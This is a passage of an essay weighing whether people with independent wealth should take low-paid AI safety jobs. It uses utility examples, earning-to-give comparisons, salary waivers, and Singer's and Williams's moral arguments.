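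A pay gap can have causes other than the attractions of the job. In a study that Williams recounts, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets compared American doctors with dentists. Doctors earned about 32% more, and the two professions needed fairly similar abilities and training, yet four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools. Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the gap was larger than it needed to be and mainly reflected limits on entry to medicine. The supply of applicants can also show whether a job's attractions make up for low pay. If the mission fully did so at CAISI, it would have plenty of good candidates, but Kratsios says that they are hard to recruit. The attractions of the work there probably don't make up for the pay gap for most of the people CAISI wants.

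### How tolerance for low pay becomes a comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they are better suited to it than to another job, relative to the other people available. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If there is room for only one person in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, which produces 8 units instead of the 6 they would produce the other way round. Dave has the comparative advantage in research, even though Carlie is better at it and he would do more good in outreach, because moving him from outreach to research loses only 3 units, while moving her loses 5.

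The result depends on places being limited or the roles complementing each other. If two people in outreach were as useful as one in each role, both Carlie and Dave should do outreach. The result also depends on people responding to each other's choices. If Dave will do outreach regardless, and there is room for only one person there, Carlie does more good in research.

Willingness to accept low pay fits the same pattern, except that people differ in what they personally give up. Two people may be equally good at a company job and equally good at a nonprofit job, so total output doesn't depend on who takes which. If one of them would hardly miss the higher salary, the two together still give up less when that person takes the nonprofit job. Rosen (1996), in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, treats compensating differences this way, as a problem of assigning workers to jobs based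 on both tastes and abilities.

In draft notes on whether to do important work oneself or pay someone else to do it, Paul Christiano (2013), who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, names unusual willingness to make sacrifices as one source of comparative advantage. His example is a person who doesn't mind working 80 hours a week in an unpleasant job that pays enough to employ several others, which is the opposite of sacrificing pay. He sets two conditions: the person must care less about their own welfare than other job-seekers do, and the sacrifice must achieve more in that job than it would in others.

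Both conditions carry over to low pay. The candidate has to mind the pay less than the other people who could do the job, and accepting it has to achieve something, which depends on the employer. At a government institute with a fixed pay scale, a candidate who can live on the salary lets the institute hire someone it would otherwise lose. At a frontier company, accepting less achieves nothing unless the person gives money away, because the company would have paid the full salary anyway. METR is somewhere in between. A candidate who would accept a lower salary only saves it money, but one who can do without equity gives it something it could not get by paying more.

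People can easily misjudge how unusual they are. 80,000 Hours warns that they tend to compare themselves with their friends instead of with everyone who might do the job. An engineer whose friends have all sold shares in AI companies may think that being able to live on $120,000 is ordinary, when it could be rare among the people CAISI might hire.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are equally able. Each could earn $500,000 a year at a company or $120,000 at a nonprofit. Ana also has $300,000 a year from investments, which would take about $7.5 million in savings if she drew 4% a year. Ben has no other income. Both have logarithmic utility, spend everything they receive and pay no tax.

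| | Income with the company job | Income with the nonprofit job | Loss in log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $800,000 | $420,000 | ln(800/420) ≈ 0.64 |
| Ben | $500,000 | $120,000 | ln(500/120) ≈ 1.43 |

Ana and Ben would each forgo $380,000 a year by taking the nonprofit post, but Ben would lose more than twice as much utility. If one must take the post while the other works for the company, the total loss is 0.64 if Ana takes it and 1.43 if Ben does. At η = 1.26, the average that Layard and colleagues estimated, Ben's loss is about 2.8 times Ana's. If Ana had $100,000 a year from investments instead of $300,000, she would lose 1.00, still less than Ben's 1.43.

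Rosen's model shows what Ana and Ben would do if they cared equally about the mission, with each valuing the nonprofit's work as much as a tripling of their spending. Ben would spend $120,000 in the nonprofit job, so a company would have to pay him $360,000 to tempt him away. It offers $500,000, and he goes. Ana would spend $420,000, so she would need $1.26 million in all, including a salary of $960,000. She stays at the nonprofit. Z is $240,000 for Ben and $840,000 for Ana, and the actual pay gap of $380,000 lies between the two. An observer might conclude that Ana cares more about AI safety, although the only difference between them is her investments.

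Ana's loss is smaller than Ben's, but neither is obviously large. Kahneman and Killingsworth found that median happiness falls by roughly 1.2 points out of 100 for each halving of income. By that measure, Ana would lose about 1.1 points and Ben about 2.5. If these figures apply to such high incomes, the pay gap would make little difference to Ben's happiness either, and premise 4 covers many people who aren't wealthy. Ben may still refuse because he wants a house or security for his children, and asking about his mood at a random moment would hardly measure how much those matter to him.

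The example leaves out that some people get more from money than others. Ana would lose as much as Ben if the same percentage change in spending mattered about 2.2 times as much to her as to him. Killingsworth found a more than fourfold difference between people who cared a lot about money and people who cared little, so a frugal Ben might lose less than an extravagant Ana.

Tax and savings make less difference to the comparison. A tax that takes the same share of all income leaves both losses unchanged, because only the ratio of the two incomes matters. A progressive tax reduces both losses. If Ben saved part of his company salary for some years before moving, he would become more like Ana.

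Real candidates are rarely equally skilled, and a modest difference in skill could outweigh the difference in cost. Jobs also differ in more than pay and mission. Leila Clark, who used to work in finance, suggests thinking of status, autonomy, stability and fun as other currencies people are paid in, and warns that it is hard to exchange one for another. Ana might dislike the nonprofit job for reasons that her investments can't fix.

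The example also assumes that the company job does neither good nor harm. If the company would have Ben work on making its models safer, leaving him there has some value. If he would speed up the development of dangerous systems, leaving him there might do more harm than leaving Ana there, or less.

Ben also may not be the alternative to Ana. If he would never apply, the good Ana does depends on how much better she is than whoever would be hired instead. 80,000 Hours advises candidates to ask employers about this, and also to ask what the other applicants would do if they did not get the job.

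Finally, the argument assumes that salaries are fixed and that nobody donates. But the nonprofit could reduce Ben's loss to match Ana's by paying him $262,500, and either of them could take the company job and donate part of the extra $380,000.

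## The alternative of earning more and giving it away

Suppose Ana takes the company job and donates $380,000 of her income every year. She lives on $420,000, as she would at the nonprofit, and loses the same 0.64 in log utility. This is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. It is the strongest objection to the argument for low-paid work, because a dollar that matters little to its owner may matter a great deal to someone else. Ana's low marginal utility gives her a reason to spend less on herself, but not a reason to take a badly paid job, since she can spend just as little while working for the company.

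The objection is stronger if Ben values the nonprofit's work as much as a tripling of his spending. He would then turn down the company's $500,000 for any nonprofit salary above about $167,000. The nonprofit offers $120,000, so Ana could close the gap with about $47,000 a year and still have $333,000 a year to give elsewhere. But if Ben cared nothing for the mission, he would want the full $500,000, and Ana would need her whole donation to persuade him. They would merely have swapped jobs, and any tax on the donation would make the swap a loss. So whether Ana should do the job or pay someone else to do it depends on what her money can buy.

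### A rule for choosing

If Ana takes the nonprofit post, the nonprofit gets her work, which does an amount of good V, and somebody else does the company job. If she takes the company job, the nonprofit gets the work of its next-best hire, the person who would fill the post without her, which does an amount of good N. Her donations do d × F of good, where F is the forgone pay and d is the good that one donated dollar does. She may also do more good or harm at the company than the person who would otherwise work there. Call that difference C, and count harm as negative. Taking the nonprofit post does more good when

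V − N > d × F + C

The nonprofit's salary drops out because the nonprofit pays somebody in either case. Ana's own spending drops out because it is the same.

Value is easiest to measure in dollars donated today to the best AI safety group Ana could fund, which makes d equal to 1. The table applies the rule to two invented nonprofits, one with many good applicants and one with few. It excludes tax and sets C, the difference Ana would make at the company, to 0.

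| | Many good applicants | Few good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Ana's work in a year | $650,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of the next-best hire's work | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| What Ana adds | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| What she could donate | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| Better choice | Company job | Nonprofit job |

Small changes can reverse the first result. If Ana's work at the company sped up dangerous systems, and the harm cancelled out the good done by $200,000 of donations, earning to give would be worth only $180,000 and she should join the nonprofit. She should also join the nonprofit if the person she displaces goes on to do useful safety work that nobody else would have done, because she then deserves credit for that work too. The second result is harder to reverse, but N is never quite zero, because even if nobody else would take the post, the nonprofit could spend the $120,000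 salary on something else.

A candidate can ask the employer whether it would rather have them or its next-best hire and $380,000 a year, a question like one 80,000 Hours suggests. Christiano thinks the employer will lean towards hiring, because it is sure to benefit from an employee's work but cannot be sure that a rejected candidate will keep donating, or will donate to that employer. He would rather look at the employer's marginal hire, meaning the best person it has not quite hired or the weakest one it has. If that person suits the job better than the candidate does, relative to what each could earn elsewhere, the employer is short of money; otherwise, it is short of people.

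### Replaceability

The philosopher Peter Unger (1996) made an early case for earning more in order to give it away in *Living High and Letting Die*, a book about what well-off people owe to distant strangers. He observed that many academics earn far less than they could because they enjoy their work. A professor of corporate law could join a top firm, donate most of the extra income to save children's lives and still live modestly well. Unger thought it "seriously wrong" for many such professors to stay in their jobs, and he said much the same about economists and scientists. His argument applies less strongly to someone whose low-paid job may itself prevent a catastrophe.

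In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) extended the case to people who could take a job that does good. His imaginary graduate, Sophie, can earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity, or $150,000 in a lucrative career, from which she would donate two thirds. She lives on $50,000 either way, but her donations could pay for two charity workers instead of one. She can also give to the very best charities and change which ones she supports later, whereas the charity job would tie her to one employer.

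MacAskill's last point is about replaceability, the extent to which the next-best hire would have made the same contribution. Charity jobs attract many applicants. If Sophie would save ten lives a week in a charity job and the person hired in her place would save nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. If she took a lucrative job and donated instead, nearly all her donations would be additional, because whoever would otherwise have that job would probably give little away.

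MacAskill guesses that Sophie could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would employ her, and that half of the good she would do as a charity worker would happen anyway. On these guesses, earning to give would do 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good as taking the charity job.

Most of that factor of 40 disappears in AI safety. The factor of ten disappears if the candidate already thinks the group offering the job is among the best to fund. The factor of two depends on what it costs to hire someone. At a nonprofit that pays $120,000 and turns good people away for lack of money, Ana's $380,000 would pay for three more of them, and earning to give would be clearly better. If the nonprofit had to match company pay, the money would hire one person at most. And if hardly any of Ana's work would happen without her, the last factor disappears too, and the two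 options are about equal.

80,000 Hours helped spread the idea of replaceability and then played it down. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it said that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. It added that anyone who concludes that they would make little difference needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors.

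Replaceability also affects how much harm someone does in the better-paid job. MacAskill argues that Sophie could do good by working as an engineer for a petrochemical company, because somebody else would otherwise do the same work and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. A researcher might similarly reason that a frontier AI company will build its models with or without them. This reasoning is least convincing for the people with the highest offers, because a company that pays a researcher over $1 million a year presumably expects the next-best hire to be noticeably worse. So a researcher who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous can't easily assume that they would be hard to replace at the nonprofit but easy to replace at the company, unless the two jobs require different skills.

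80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, recommends only jobs that are neutral or good for society. The guide once featured Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. FTX collapsed, billions of dollars of customers' money went missing, and a court sent him to prison for fraud. 80,000 Hours now thinks people should almost never do harm for the sake of a greater good, even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm.

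### What it costs to hire someone else

Christiano starts with a volunteer who lives on savings and does an amount of good V on a project. The volunteer could instead take an ordinary job that pays S and use the money to hire Alice, who earns S′ elsewhere and would do V′ of good on the project. The salary pays for S/S′ people like Alice. Leaving to earn money is therefore better when V′ × S/S′ is greater than V, which is the same as

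V′/S′ > V/S

Suppose the volunteer does 100 units of good and could earn $500,000 elsewhere. If Alice would do 60 units for a salary of $250,000, the volunteer should leave, because donating the $500,000 would fund two people like her, who would do 120 units together. If Alice's salary is also $500,000, the donation would fund only one such person, who would do 60 units, so the volunteer should stay.

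Christiano thinks people often overlook the second case, in which Alice is less useful to the project and just as expensive. A talented young person may expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology. That seems enough to employ several researchers for life, but equally talented researchers could presumably earn as much themselves. If they do research for much less, they probably love it, and a higher salary may not be enough to move them to a project they find less interesting.

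Christiano also argues that a person's best skill is more likely to be something an ordinary employer will pay for than something one particular project needs, which favours earning. But he adds that people who care about a project work harder on it in ways no manager can check, which favours direct work. In 2013 he thought effective altruists undervalued direct work, and he tentatively recommended it to anyone unsure of their comparative advantage. He questioned how much the flexibility of money is worth, because donors can wait until they know which projects are best, but they mostly find out because other people have been doing the work.

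Money is also a poor substitute for ability in research. Two researchers who are each half as good as another can rarely replace that person, because each needs managing and training. Christiano notes that an employer may not want someone two thirds as productive at any salary. When the people in question can earn $1 million a year, even a $10 billion fund pays for only 10,000 years of their work, or 250 careers of 40 years.

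The best reply for earning to give is that good candidates often exist, and some of them only need a salary. Christiano agrees that earning makes sense when a project has more enthusiasts than funders. Those with a comparative advantage in earning should then fund the others. Earning also makes sense for someone who gets as much satisfaction from donating as other people get from doing the job, since doing the job themselves would give them no extra satisfaction. Ana may be such a person. If so, she should fund Ben, who would enjoy the work, regardless of her investments.

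Defenders of direct work can reply that people do not treat a pay cut and a donation alike. Many people take pay cuts far larger than any donation they would make, even though in theory someone who would do a job for half their present pay should be equally willing to keep their present job and donate half. They take the cut because they value the work itself and make the decision only once. A donor has to give up $380,000 again every year, while working with colleagues who spend what they earn. MacAskill accepts that donors may burn out, fail to get the lucrative job or lose their ideals, and he suggests that they commit themselves with a public declaration or even a legally binding deed. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people stick to their plans over ten years. If Ana doubts that she would stick to hers, she should use a figure lower than $380,000 in the rule.

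Today 80,000 Hours uses earning to give as a baseline for comparing jobs, though it does not think this is usually the best way to do good. A person can estimate how much they could donate from the best-paid harmless job they would do well in, then ask whether any direct job would do more good than those donations. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, who earned $250,000 at Google and donated half of it, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. Now that he works on pandemic detection, his family expects to do most of its good through its work.

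### Putting a price on a year of safety work

Applying the rule to a real person requires an estimate of V − N. In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to make one while choosing between AI safety research and founding a company to donate the profits. The student built a calculator that estimates the good done by one more early-career researcher and converts it into the equivalent amount of donations to the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

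The default settings are a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% reduction in that risk for each doubling of all the safety research done so far. The researcher graduates in 2029 and works until about 2033, when AI takes over the work. Because beginners produce less, this adds about 1.7 years of average work to a total of roughly 15,000. The student assumes that 30% of the researcher's contribution would not have happened otherwise, and that about 90 billion present and future lives are at stake. On these assumptions, the career does as much good as donating $5.1 million to GiveWell's charities in each of those years.

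Few people could donate that much, so the student concluded that research was the better choice. But the inputs multiply together, and nobody has measured the most important ones. The student admits making up the effect of each doubling. If it is 3% instead of 5%, the figure drops to about $1 million a year. A panel of skilled forecasters put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and using that as the chance of catastrophe would cut the original figure to about $2.5 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive would cut the original figure to about $450,000. Making both of these last two changes gives about $230,000, which a researcher at a frontier company could donate every year.

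A bigger problem is that the comparison with GiveWell's charities shows, at most, that AI safety is a better cause than preventing malaria. To choose between the two careers, the student needs to know how much good the same money would do in AI safety. If $200,000 would let a safety group hire another beginner of equal ability whom it could not otherwise afford, donating $200,000 does about as much good as taking the job. This holds whether a year of the work is worth $5 million or $50,000, because d rises and falls with V. The estimate also assumes that safety research helps. Some critics think that a good deal of it has made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If they are right, funding more of it would be harmful, as would taking the job.

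### Waiving pay instead of donating it

Someone who works for a nonprofit can give money to it through a salary waiver, choosing to be paid less than the post offers and leaving the rest with the employer. *Passing Up Pay* (Kaufman, 2022) compared a waiver with a donation for a couple whose employers would pay them a combined $300,000.

| | Donate half | Waive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay received | $300,000 | $130,000 |
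| Donation | $150,000 | $0 |
| Tax paid by the couple | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Tax paid by the employers | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| Left for the couple | $99,000 | $99,000 |

The couple live equally well either way, but $33,000 less goes in tax with the waiver. The American tax deduction for donations applies to federal income tax, but Social Security, Medicare and, in Massachusetts, state taxes are charged on the whole salary, including the part the couple give away. The waiver saves the employers $183,000 in pay and tax, while the donation gives a charity $150,000. Donating to another group is therefore better only if that group does at least 22% more good with each dollar than the employers do.

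Someone who waives part of their salary cannot choose who receives the money. *Consider Earning Less* (ElliotJDavies, 2023) urged people in jobs funded by effective altruist donors to think about taking less pay, because money had become scarce, good projects were going unfunded, and salaries had not fallen. The author announced a cut in their own pay to "minimum wage" that October. One commenter objected that few people work for the group that would do the most good with an extra dollar, so most should take the full salary and donate the difference elsewhere. Another replied that if the big funders share out money sensibly, an extra dollar should do about as much good at one group as at another, so the tax saving from taking less pay would decide the matter.

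A commenter on ElliotJDavies's post pointed out that a salary waiver works like a grant that the employer can spend only on one employee. In a round of layoffs, the employer may keep that person and lay off a slightly better colleague who costs twice as much. Kaufman worries that an employee who asks for the full salary back might seem disloyal, and that an employer may agree to a high nominal salary because it never has to pay it. If the nominal salary is inflated in this way, the employee is giving away less than it seems.

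A donation also leaves better records than a salary waiver. A donor gets a tax receipt from the charity, while someone who waives salary gets at most a letter from the employer. A mortgage lender will look at what that person was paid, and a journalist may report that they promised to give away half their income and have donated nothing. Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate 10% of income, told Kaufman that it would count a waiver toward the pledge if it was voluntary and easy to reverse.

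In January 2025 Kaufman eventually asked his employer to cut his pay by $15,000 a year, or 10% (Kaufman 2025, *Voluntary Salary Reduction*). In August he raised the cut to $135,000 a year, because his salary had gone up and his wife's employer had stopped allowing waivers. He did not count the original cut towards the family's target of giving away half its income, just as he had never counted the pay he lost by leaving Google. He ended the waiver in March 2026 to have more options for his donations.

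### Gifts from the staff of AI companies

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) noted that many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and might soon be rich, and he expected their donations to change what his own could achieve. He imagined other donors giving his favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of its budget in the first year but 1% in the second. Charities also need time to hire and grow, so they would do more with the money if it came early.

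Michael Dickens, a commenter, put the chance of an Anthropic stock market listing by the end of 2028 at 30%. The listing came in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity, by TechCrunch's estimate, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion under its matching scheme, at a share price of $95. Anthropic has put another 5% of its stock, then worth about $74 billion, into its own fund. Its seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their personal stakes, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price.

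Sam Anschell of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving argued in *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026) that earning to give will become relatively less useful as this money arrives. He thinks it plausible that if a cause has twice as much funding, the next dollar does half as much good. That would reverse the first of Ana's two choices, because her $380,000 would do as much good as $190,000 does today, which is less than the $200,000 she adds at the nonprofit. The new money would also pay for more researchers, so Ana's work might lose some of its value too. Her work would lose less value where few people have the necessary skills, since money cannot quickly increase their number.

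The drop could be larger, judging by some invented but not unreasonable figures. Suppose AI safety groups spend $1 billion a year. If the employees' pledges and the company's match, $76 billion in all, reached charities over ten years and a quarter of that money went to AI safety, the groups would have an extra $1.9 billion a year. On Anschell's assumption, a donated dollar would then do about a third as much good as it does now.

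For someone who could work at Anthropic, however, the company's matching scheme favors earning more and giving it away. Anthropic adds one share for each share that a newer employee pledges, and three for each share pledged by those who have been there longer. If Ana joined and pledged $380,000 in shares a year on the newer employees' terms, charities would get $760,000, more than the $700,000 she adds even at the nonprofit with few good applicants. That advantage lasts only if a donated dollar keeps doing nearly as much good as it does today and Anthropic would not otherwise have given away the matching shares. Ana would also have to decide whether working there does harm.

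The money may come slowly or not at all. The limits on selling and transferring shares will delay most employees' gifts until spring 2027, and donor-advised funds, the accounts where many donors hold money set aside for charity, have no deadline for paying it out. The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks that AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones but that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) estimates the charitable assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. At a spending rate of 10%, that would be $40 billion a year, but the amount could vary enormously because it depends on the value of two companies.

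Big funders can also anticipate the new money and spend more of their own now, which would spread the fall in the value of a donated dollar over several years. Coefficient Giving has already increased its pledges. Someone who starts earning to give in 2027 may therefore have missed the best years for it. The blogger Lydia Nottingham adds that people may have few years left to earn, because she expects AI to replace a typical London technology worker within about two to six years, before that person has donated more than $100,000 to $300,000. A reader replied that this assumes very rapid progress in AI. If she is right, safety researchers may also have few working years, but those would be the years when their work matters most.

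The gifts will not reach every group equally. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), groups that test models or do alignment research will probably do well, while PauseAI is unlikely to get much. Election law caps what each person can give to a candidate, so large donors cannot meet all of a campaign's needs, and small donations to candidates remain valuable.

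METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so a researcher who takes a job at one of those companies instead of at METR probably can't make up for it by donating to METR. The same researcher could donate to METR while working at a trading firm.

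## How much sacrifice can be asked

Ana might reject both options that do good, take the company job, donate nothing and spend the extra $380,000 a year on herself. Premise 5 of the argument, that great good is worth doing when it requires little sacrifice, gives her a reason not to do this, but doesn't by itself establish a duty.

### Singer's principle

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), by the philosopher Peter Singer, makes the best-known argument that people can have a duty to help because it would require little sacrifice. Singer wrote it while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. He argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A more moderate version requires them to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything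 morally significant. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. For Singer, it makes no difference how far away the child is or how many other people could help.

Under the strong version, people must keep giving until giving another dollar would hurt them as much as it would help somebody else. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth a/c to a person who spends c, where a is a multiplier for how much that person gets out of money. If the dollar would do an amount of good g elsewhere, the person may stop giving once a/c = g, which happens when their spending has fallen to a/g. Donors with the same multiplier must go down to the same level of spending, so a rich donor must give far more than a poorer one. A donor whose multiplier is half as large must go down to half that level. People therefore have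 to give more if they are richer or get less out of money. Singer accepted that the strong version would leave donors living very nearly as the refugees did.

People usually have to either take a job or turn it down, so they don't need to work out how much to give up before stopping. Under the strong version, Ana and Ben ought to take the nonprofit job if the extra good exceeds their loss, which is 0.64 a year for Ana and 1.43 for Ben. If the extra good were worth as much as tripling one other person's spending (1.10), Ana would have a duty to take the job and Ben would not. But if each of them could expect to save even one life, the good would be many times greater than either loss, and both would have a duty to take the job.

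The moderate version distinguishes between Ana and Ben because it depends on what each would lose. Ana would still have $420,000 a year, and it is hard to name anything morally significant she would lose. Ben might have to give up a home near his children's school. Singer left readers to decide what is morally significant. In a later postscript, he conceded to a critic, John Arthur, that people could disagree about this without being obviously irrational.

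Singer applied his principle to work as well as donations. He concluded that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, while allowing that exhausted people achieve less. But this doesn't favour low-paid jobs in particular, since Ana might prevent more harm by taking the company job and donating.

### Is a pay cut too much to ask?

The demandingness objection is that a moral view requires people to give up too much. Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, traces it to the idea that people should have wide freedom to do as they like if they harm nobody. Singer's principle would leave little of that freedom.

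MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, answer the objection by asking for much less. They hold that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. By the middle class they mean the top half of earners, apart from people with unusually high living costs. They estimate that having 10% less income lowers an average American's happiness by about 0.1 points out of 10, and that the pleasure of giving may offset some of this loss.

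The 10% standard is common among effective altruists and, as Berg (2024) notes, resembles the tithe in Jewish, Christian and Latter-day Saint traditions. Berg's paper covers donations and leaves the question of careers open. Pay cuts in AI safety are often much larger than 10%. The table extends the 0.1-point estimate to larger cuts, assuming that happiness rises with the logarithm of spending, and compares the results with Kahneman and Killingsworth's mood data.

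| Change | Loss in log utility | Fall in happiness out of 10, from the 0.1-point estimate | Fall in happiness out of 10, from the mood data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away 10% | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Giving away half | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Ana's move to the nonprofit | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Ben's move to the nonprofit | 1.43 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Ana's pay cut is about as demanding as giving away half her income, and MacAskill (2011) questioned whether even that was too much to ask. Ben's pay cut is harder to defend as undemanding. Judging by the mood data, he would barely notice it, but by the estimate that MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord themselves use, he would lose more than a point out of 10.

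They also argue that morality can require a great deal of people when the stakes are high, which might justify asking Ben for more than 10%. The stakes of an AI catastrophe would be high, but the stakes of Ben's own decision are only the difference he would make to its likelihood.

Aloyo has three objections that bear on pay cuts. The first concerns a school secretary who takes home $40,000 a year in New York, where the median rent for a one-bedroom flat was about $2,700 a month and childcare costs about $15,000 a year. Together, these exceed the secretary's pay. The second is that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so comparing a richer person with a poorer one understates how bad it feels to become poorer. On that view, a pay cut hurts someone who has lived on a company salary more than a graduate who has never had one. The third is that income alone is a poor measure, because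 two people on the same salary may differ greatly in wealth. Aloyo prefers a rule under which richer people give a larger share, which would require more of Ana than of Ben.

### How a job differs from a donation

MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord count only losses of well-being or self-interest as sacrifices, which, as Aloyo explains, leaves out losses of autonomy and of the chance to pursue one's own projects. That is reasonable for a modest donation, since donors keep the same work and friends. But a job determines what people do all day, whom they do it with, where they live and what work they can get next. Donors can also give a little less next year, whereas few employers let someone do a tenth of a job.

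These differences can make it easier or harder to ask people for direct work than for money. Suppose Ana would find the nonprofit's work so dull that it would be as bad for her as halving her spending. Her total loss would be 0.64 + 0.69 = 1.33. If Ben would enjoy the work as much as a tripling of his spending, his loss would be only 1.43 − 1.10 = 0.33. Ana's loss would be about four times Ben's, although money matters less to her. Evidence that giving reduces donors' happiness only slightly therefore shows that the lower pay would be bearable, but not that the job would be.

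Taking a low-paid job has several other drawbacks that are easy to miss when one looks only at the marginal utility of money. The most serious is the loss of security for dependants such as children, who share the risk without having agreed to it. Suppose a parent on a short contract has an equal chance of having $120,000 or $40,000 to spend next year. The average is $80,000, but under logarithmic utility the parent is only as well off as someone who is sure of having about $69,000.

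Some people also sacrifice status. If an engineer leaves a famous company for a fellowship that pays $1,250 a week, relatives may see the move as a demotion and former colleagues may stop asking the engineer for advice. Having investments doesn't protect much against this, because few people know about them.

Low pay can also weaken someone's position when they next negotiate a salary. If a company offers Ben 20% more than his current pay, he would be offered $144,000 after three years at the nonprofit, instead of $600,000. Many employers look at skills instead of past pay, but a candidate with no better offer still has little to bargain with.

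Some people may find it hard to return to a well-paid career. A researcher who has spent three years at a university, without the companies' early access to new models, may be out of date. Someone who left Anthropic before its value rose could go back, but not at the old share price. People who test models at METR may have less trouble, because companies need that skill too.

When ElliotJDavies urged people to consider earning less, the commenter lincolnq told them to "take resentment buildup seriously" and said that anyone with even a small chance of resenting the decision later should probably not make it. That is a sensible test for a voluntary salary reduction, since an employee can choose to keep the full salary. It is too strict for choosing a career, since anyone might come to resent a job, including a well-paid one that they took against their conscience.

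Resentment harms the work as well as the worker. In the earlier example of a nonprofit with few good applicants, Ana did more good by taking the job. If resentment or exhaustion cut the value of her work by a third, what she adds would fall from $700,000 a year to about $367,000. She could donate more than that from the company job, so it would become the better choice.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gives similar advice in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. He thinks AI could make this the most important century in human history, but he warns that a "time to be a hero" attitude could be harmful. He advises people to work "intensely but sustainably", look after their mental health and wait to take an AI job until they find one that suits them very well. His advice applies to rich candidates too, because savings can pay for a holiday or a therapist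 but can't make someone better suited to a job.

### George the chemist

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A calculation of well-being could, at least in principle, include all the sacrifices discussed so far. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, that such a calculation leaves something out however many sacrifices it includes.

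Williams imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

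A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Bernard Williams rejects the defence that the calculation should count how miserable George would be in the job. If taking the job is best, then George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. A utilitarian who did count such feelings would also have to count the discomfort bigots feel at living near a minority they dislike, and might end up favouring the minority's removal.

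Bernard Williams's own objection concerns the source of George's actions. People have tastes, but they also build their lives around commitments, which may be to a person, a cause or a career. George's opposition to these weapons may be such a commitment. A utilitarian treats it as one satisfaction among many, which George should give up because other people's plans happen to make that the best option. If the rival candidate had been lazy, the utilitarian could have let George refuse. Williams thinks it absurd to expect people to set aside their deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation. He calls this an attack on their integrity because it cuts them off from their own actions.

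Some safety researchers are in George's position. A researcher who thinks frontier AI companies are reckless may get an offer from one, and a friend may point out that the company will otherwise hire somebody less careful. A researcher with savings doesn't need the salary as George does, so they have one less reason to accept. But the friend's argument is just as strong as in George's case, and the only objection to it is the researcher's integrity.

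Integrity can also count against taking a low-paid safety job. Suppose a mathematician with inherited money has spent ten years on number theory and would be good at safety research. A utilitarian may tell her to switch because companies are racing to build powerful AI. Her inheritance means she can afford to switch, but it doesn't change how much number theory means to her, so staying would not be simply selfish.

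Bernard Williams argues that people should not be required to give up the commitments central to their lives whenever doing so would produce more good. Many people who turn down low-paid AI safety jobs can't use this defence, because Williams does not object to weighing ordinary projects against the general good. For example, someone who already cares about AI safety but refuses a post because they want a bigger house is acting on a preference rather than a commitment of that kind.

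Bernard Williams also doesn't think integrity should always come first. In his other example, a captain is about to have 20 villagers shot, and offers to let 19 of them go if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should accept. More lives are at stake in an AI catastrophe than in Jim's village, but Jim can be fairly sure of saving 19 people, while one more researcher can only make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Williams adds that it may matter that the villagers are real people in front of Jim, not hypothetical or future ones. A low-paid safety job therefore seems closer to George's case than to Jim's, unless the candidate has skills that hardly anyone else has.

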